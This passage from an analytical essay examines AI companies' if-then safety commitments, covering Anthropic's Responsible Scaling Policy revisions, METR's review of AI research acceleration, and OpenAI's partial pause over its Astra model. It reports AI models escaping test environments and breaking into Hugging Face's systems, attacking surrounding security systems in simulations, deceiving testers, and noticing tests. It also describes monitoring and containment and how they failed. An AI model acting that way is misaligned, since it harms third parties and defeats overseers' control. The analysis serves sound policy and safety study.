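The EU code therefore comes closest to requiring a halt, but it applies only to companies that sign it and relies heavily on their own judgement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the European and Californian rules, so their contents matter beyond the companies that write them.

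### Safety levels and the first promise

Anthropic modelled its 2023 policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, required stronger protection than the one below. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It required strong measures against misuse and enough security that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the necessary safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

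The first version had a numerical buffer, measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The tests were supposed to raise an alarm while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, and Anthropic was to repeat them at least every time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm in one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that level.

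That calculation assumes that testers can tell how far away the dangerous level is. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a distance with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round of tests three days late and, in others, left out some basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing buffer is the most serious, because without it a warning might come too late.

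The second version, in October 2024, required the company to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. This let testers use better methods as they learned, but made it harder for outsiders to know beforehand which result would trigger the safeguards. The table lists the main changes between versions.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
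|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, and a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Flexible testing; a new threshold for AI research; a threshold for models that copy themselves and act alone becomes a "checkpoint" for further testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two AI research thresholds instead of one; a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | A narrower ASL-3 security standard |
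| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause; safety roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold; a statement that the company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 followed in July 2026 and was the latest when Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold.

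### The safeguards that came on time

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model could give dangerous help with weapons. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, given the model's knowledge of the subject, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model could give such help. The safeguards included tighter security for the model's weights, and separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen conversations for dangerous content.

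This is the best example of the policy working as Karnofsky intended. The company treated doubt as a reason for more protection and had prepared the safeguards before the doubt arose. But because the safeguards were ready, the episode did not show whether Anthropic would have held back a valuable model without them. The Helsinki geothermal project also never reached its red light, so nobody learned what would have happened after a halt.

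The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time also left some room to avoid a halt. If the company could not apply the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That version was only days old when Claude Opus 4 came out. It had removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who turns thief, from the list of people the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Defending against such people is very difficult, and the old standard may have been unrealistic. But when a company changes a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders have little way to tell whether the company was fixing a mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

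### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's AI research threshold because it could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out this ability with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the one the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

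Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not specify in advance which tests or safeguards more capable models would need, and that its fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid.

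An Anthropic board member said the company preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Kvamsdal and colleagues had used the same image to argue for fixed catch rules. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, which are also the conditions in which a company would be most tempted to break a promise to pause.

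The competition argument is stronger than it may first appear, but it depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, it falls to about 7.8 per cent, so the pause helps a little. The pause makes matters worse only if it leads the other four to become more dangerous, perhaps because they feel less pressure to match a careful rival. The risk from each of them would have to rise to about 2.5 per cent to cancel out the benefit. Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, but its policy gives no estimate of how likely that is.

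### What replaced it

The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are demanding. For AI that can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even teams with the backing of leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. Its own plans have three main parts:

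- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment and other safeguards that are explicitly "not hard commitments";
- a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them;
- outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

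Anthropic still promises in the policy to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but this duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their safety or delay until it can.

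These promises do not cover the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, much as one member of CCAMLR can block a new limit on krill fishing. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it does not know what its competitors are doing, whereas CCAMLR keeps the catch in an exploratory fishery low until it has enough data.

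The company can still choose to stop. Version 3.4 adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy does not cover. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether work continues. If their case depends largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. These are real checks, but everyone who can order a stop belongs to the company or to a body within its structure.

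### How the AI research threshold works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the AI research threshold. The first is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
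- It is plausible that a substantial part of this increase comes from automating research, such that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two such years it grows 81-fold, so a company that doubled its rate would achieve that growth in one. Making researchers twice as productive probably would not be enough, because progress also depends on computing power.

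The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, which is sensible for a technology that changes quickly. A company that waited for several model generations to confirm a doubling would learn of it well after it had begun. An expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, though in this case the company's expectation led it to declare the threshold met earlier than it would have from measurements alone.

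### METR's assessment

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already found in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the company had used a small staff survey, although earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such survey questions accurately.

Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report.

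METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, and published their findings on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

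The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. The policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling.

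These figures do not show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of exactly two, because the interval extends well to either side of it. The company was like the ferry captain whose depth sounder is too inaccurate to separate the alarm level from the limit. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not reflect more complicated work. A precautionary rule would treat the threshold as crossed once the interval included it. Under that rule Anthropic was late, because METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold with the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR did agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

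The public cannot fully check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they affected its conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, whereas the submitters in the salmon case could at least challenge the company's model at a public hearing. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of having the report at all, but supports a suggestion that Congress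 should subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also argues that the speed-up in researchers' work must be much larger than two. Better methods are only one source of progress, so methods would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

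rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra puts the figure at around ten, because each new improvement is harder to find. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12, but METR's earlier warning about staff surveys applies to that number too.

A fixed buffer also lasts less time when progress is faster. If a model is one year from a dangerous capability at the old pace, it is six months away at double the pace. A Risk Report published every six months would then cover as much progress as a year did at the old pace, so a company would have to publish twice as often to keep the same margin.

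### What happened at the threshold

At the beginning of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amendment to the filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

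The policy did not require the company to stop. Under its own plans for this threshold, Anthropic was to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, test its models for dangerous goals and publish the results. It also had to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report covering a model past the threshold. If Anthropic concluded that a model in internal use posed significantly greater risks than those it had already analysed, it had to publish an analysis within 30 days.

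Anthropic would have had a duty to delay if clear evidence had shown that no competitor was close. That would be difficult to show because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has described similar acceleration. Under the 2023 policy, the decision would have depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate for such a model. Whether Anthropic must stop under the 2026 policy depends mainly on the state of the competition, so the same finding about a model may or may not lead to a delay.

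Anthropic's threshold therefore triggers reporting, review and further safety work, but in most circumstances it is not a hard limit. Such a trigger can still be useful, as the outside review gave the public a much better account of the acceleration than the company's August report had. Anthropic followed its rule, but so did Cuadrilla after the red light at Preston New Road, where the rule required too little.

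### The critics and the replies

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The nonprofit had gathered signatures from people who usually disagree about AI, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and counted more than 1,000 within a week. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its promise to pause.

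The plans Anthropic described to investors support part of this complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company in that position would have to give up its main strategy to stop at the AI research threshold, so it has a stronger reason to continue than a krill company that has caught most of its quota.

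Other critics focus on the broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic went back on its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. That is a fair description of adaptive management, and the company published each new version with its reasons. But the main reason for this change was competition, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because a company with no rivals can slow down without losing much.

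A better answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that a company can consistently support an industry-wide slowdown, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in September 2026, while refusing to pause alone. A krill company could likewise support a lower catch limit for the entire fleet while refusing to keep only its own boats in port. How persuasive this answer is depends on how hard Anthropic works for a shared limit and on whether anyone can measure capabilities well enough to enforce one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took up the measurement problem in December.

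A broader criticism applies the if-then idea to the past. Suppose someone in 2020 had written a commitment to pause if an AI model deceived people or pretended to share its makers' goals. Models have since done these things, at least in experiments, so companies bound by that commitment would already have paused. On this view, companies should act as though they had made the promise and pause until safety researchers agree on the safeguards. They should do so even if it is unclear whether a model crossed each line, because a rule that prevents harm has to apply when a model looks potentially dangerous.

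One reply is that people in 2020 would have chosen these lines without knowing what such models would be like. A model that deceives a tester but has no way to cause serious damage would not meet Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire. If experience shows that a capability is less dangerous than people feared, it is reasonable to move the line. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in 2024 when it turned its threshold for self-copying models into a checkpoint, saying it no longer thought the original level of ability required ASL-3 safeguards.

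However, a company can give the same explanation each time a model approaches a line. Looking back to 2020 suggests that a commitment should state beforehand what evidence would justify changing it, though it does not prove that companies should have paused. Irwin and Conroy's approach to fishery limits would require such a statement, which would let someone other than the company judge whether the evidence had appeared. No version of Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision to an outsider, and the only real test of whether Anthropic would stop for missing safeguards never took place. OpenAI's partial pause over its Astra model in 2026 is some evidence that a company can stop part of its work without waiting for its rivals.

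## OpenAI's Astra model and the Critical threshold in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on an unreleased model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra was able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI had never paused development over safety concerns before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By the beginning of September, it had restarted its largest training run and was preparing to release the model.

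### High, Critical and the duty to halt

OpenAI first published its if-then commitments in December 2023 and applied the 2025 version, its *Preparedness Framework*, to Astra. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It aims to prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is about ten times the damage Karnofsky had in mind for his tripwires.

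For cybersecurity, the framework has two levels:

- A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.
- A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only a general goal.

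Neither definition contains a number. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a level, but the final conclusion is a judgement based on all the evidence. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as sounding "extremely high".

A model at the High threshold needs strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards such a model requires, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI could meet that condition just by writing the standards down, but elsewhere the framework is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

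OpenAI had not written any Critical standards when it published this version of the framework in April 2025. The appendix lists detailed safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision, but no outsider has to approve it.

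### From doubt to release plans

In the weeks before the pause, models escaped from OpenAI's test environments at least three times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. In one case, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, but that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece.

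On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring for dangerous actions whenever Astra was used as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

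Activities that met the new controls continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still planned to release the model eventually. The company also continued other cybersecurity work and, within days, gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

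On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a larger slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs and looked for more evidence of alignment.

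The two-week pause probably began before the finding about Astra. If it lasted a full two weeks and was over by 18 August, it started no later than 4 August, two days before the finding. Axios reports that an OpenAI employee said at a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI later described the pause as coming after the Hugging Face break-in, although it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to it. The break-in is therefore at least as likely as the Critical threshold to have caused the pause.

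On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). It reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported. These examples are serious, but they cover only a few products, and one of the Critical conditions refers to "many" systems. OpenAI said its wider investigation supported the designation.

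In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to release Astra to the public with strong restrictions on cybersecurity work. It would first give a small group of testers the model's most advanced cyber functions, then expand access for defenders.

### What stopped and why it restarted

The table brings together what OpenAI disclosed about each part of the slowdown.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed | Reason OpenAI gave for resuming |
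|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced models running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Right after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case over several weeks | New security controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Probably by 4 August | By 18 August | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| Astra activities without the new controls | 7 August | In stages, with many still paused on 18 August | Each activity moved to a more secure environment |
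| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Not disclosed | Still on hold on 1 September | None yet |

The largest run resumed three weeks after OpenAI first announced that Astra might be Critical, and four days before it made the designation official. OpenAI did not publish the requirements in enough detail for outsiders to check whether the run met them. It also did not say who approved the restart or what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

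In OpenAI's published tests, which tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI also needs the classifiers and account monitoring it uses to catch what the model fails to refuse.

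OpenAI also tested whether the models would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave them very hard tasks in a simulation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, got a different result when it tested Astra before the public release, using fully simulated cyber evaluations with the safety classifiers turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI and OpenAI used different scenarios, so both results may be correct. But if changing the scenario can reverse the comparison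 between two models, a good result in one set of tests is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. This matters for the restart because OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with its largest run.

### The price of monitoring

Much of OpenAI's case for resuming relies on closer monitoring. As OpenAI describes the system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

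OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. At that rate, a company with a fixed supply of computers would get about 17 per cent less of this work done, because work that used 100 units of computing power would now need 120. Unlike a pause, which ends, the monitoring reduces output for as long as it continues, and a rival that skips it avoids that loss.

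Delays in stopping a model contribute to overshoot. Under the August targets, a model could continue for up to an hour after the system first detected a serious problem. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It was also training models offline, and the work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because most of the hour in the August plan was for noticing and judging the problem.

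Offline training depends on containment that a Critical model may be unusually good at breaking. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new containment, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the findings. It is reassuring that the company looked for such weaknesses, but the findings show that strong isolation can have flaws its designers did not foresee.

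### Later tests of the rating

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular describes one set of tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, which Irregular calls Elite.

On 1 December, AISI published a test that closely matches the second Critical condition, a new attack on a hardened target. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time, so the test separated the models the same way OpenAI's ratings did.

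Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both models. Its test is better evidence than a company's own assessment, but it used one simulated network. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no security team, and a setup error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The test measured the models' capabilities, and members of the public using the released version would not have the same access.

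GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an hour's delay in stopping a model could allow almost a fifth of such an attack to run. The newer model's median cost was also about 60 per cent lower than its predecessor's. Both models have the same rating because Critical is the framework's highest level. OpenAI still has to review a much more capable model before releasing it, but no further threshold would require another halt.

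### Whether the commitment worked

On the favourable reading, the if-then commitment worked as intended. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution, as Anthropic had when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and announced the problem within a day. It held back valuable work while it built the protections it lacked, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was proud it was "erring on the side of caution". The AISI results later suggested that the caution was justified.

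The framework also avoids a weakness of Anthropic's 2026 policy, because the duty to halt does not depend on what competitors are doing. However, OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

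The Next Web asked whether OpenAI had caught the problem "in time, or too late". The unfavourable reading is that it was too late, because Astra already had its abilities when staff read the test results. The framework requires automated tests before a model's release but sets no fixed schedule for testing during training, so a model could pass the threshold some time before anyone checks. Unlike an earthquake sequence, which may keep growing after the pumps stop, a paused model does not become more capable. But it can still be stolen or escape, and OpenAI's containment had just failed with other models.

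OpenAI was also working out the rule as it applied it. It had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but had not done so. It had time to make the update, since it released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating in February 2026, about six months before it could no longer rule out a Critical one. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

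It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to the existing wording. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified Critical standards, but it stopped only the activities that did not meet its new controls. In its defence, the duty applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI only suspected that Astra had. OpenAI could also argue that the new controls were the missing standards, but its August posts describe kinds of protection, such as stronger isolation, without stating how much protection a Critical model needs. The 2025 critique had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance.

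An adaptive manager should revise a rule after a failure. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident that its test environments were too weak and that it had to monitor more of its internal work. But the company was writing the conditions for restarting while its own largest run was waiting to restart, and it needed nobody else's approval. King Salmon also postponed some of its standards until after it had permission, but it could not put a farm in the water until the council had approved its baseline data.

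A month after the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stronger rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this standard practice, and its *Safety* page lists no new Preparedness Framework among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November. A published safety case for the run that resumed on 28 August would have let outsiders judge the evidence for restarting it.

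The threshold changed what OpenAI did, as the favourable reading claims. The company restricted Astra, added monitoring and delayed the release, although the Hugging Face incident may have done as much to cause the broader pause. But the threshold did not act as a hard limit on capability, because OpenAI had a model that was probably past it, continued some work on that model throughout, and later released it with safeguards.

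The pause was also short, because engineers could build most of the missing protections, such as isolated networks and monitors, in a few weeks. If the missing safeguard were a reliable way to tell whether a model is aligned, nobody could predict how long a pause would last, and a company that paused alone could fall far behind. By October, OpenAI was calling for joint action by AI companies and governments to control the pace of development.

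## Proposals for shared capability ceilings

In late 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic began to propose limits that all the leading developers would accept together, so that no company would have to pause alone. Some want a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable a model may become before stated safety conditions are met. Others want to limit how fast capabilities grow. Both approaches require the developers to agree first on what to measure.

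### Pachocki's limit on loss

The most specific proposal came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

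Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Engineers then test it on text it has not seen and calculate its loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. A lower loss means a better model, so a ceiling on capability is a minimum for the loss.

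OpenAI had not published its own values before. It measured them on a set of its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

- about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT;
- about 0.91 for GPT-4;
- about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics;
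- 0.68 to 0.70 for the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

The step from 0.76 to the range Pachocki is worried about is roughly as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although the numerical differences look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the example, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well by then, and models to notice more often when someone is testing them.

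That is an argument for putting the first limit somewhere above 0.70. However, Pachocki did not say where it should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Loss has two advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, writes that loss has remained useful while models keep mastering the benchmarks researchers write for them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Engineers can also watch the loss during training, so they could stop a run before it reached the limit. OpenAI had to wait for test results to learn what Astra could do.

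The main weakness of a limit on loss is that nobody knows which dangers appear at which loss. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Developers could measure precisely how close they were to a limit of 0.72, for example, without knowing whether serious danger begins at 0.70 or had already begun at 0.76.

### Limits relative to people

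On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader version in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control over the future. They think every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

Their essay proposes two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

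Unlike a fixed limit, a limit set relative to human ability rises as people become more capable. Suppose developers could measure ability on a single scale, people scored 100, and the limit was twice the human level. If better education and AI assistants raised the human score to 150, the limit would rise from 200 to 300, and the permitted gap between AI and people would grow from 100 points to 150. Yet people might be no better at detecting a deceptive model. The second principle should prevent the limit from rising in that case, but only if someone checks the safeguards properly.

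Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". But a loss of 0.76 does not show how far a model's abilities are above or below people's, so their first principle would also need another measure.

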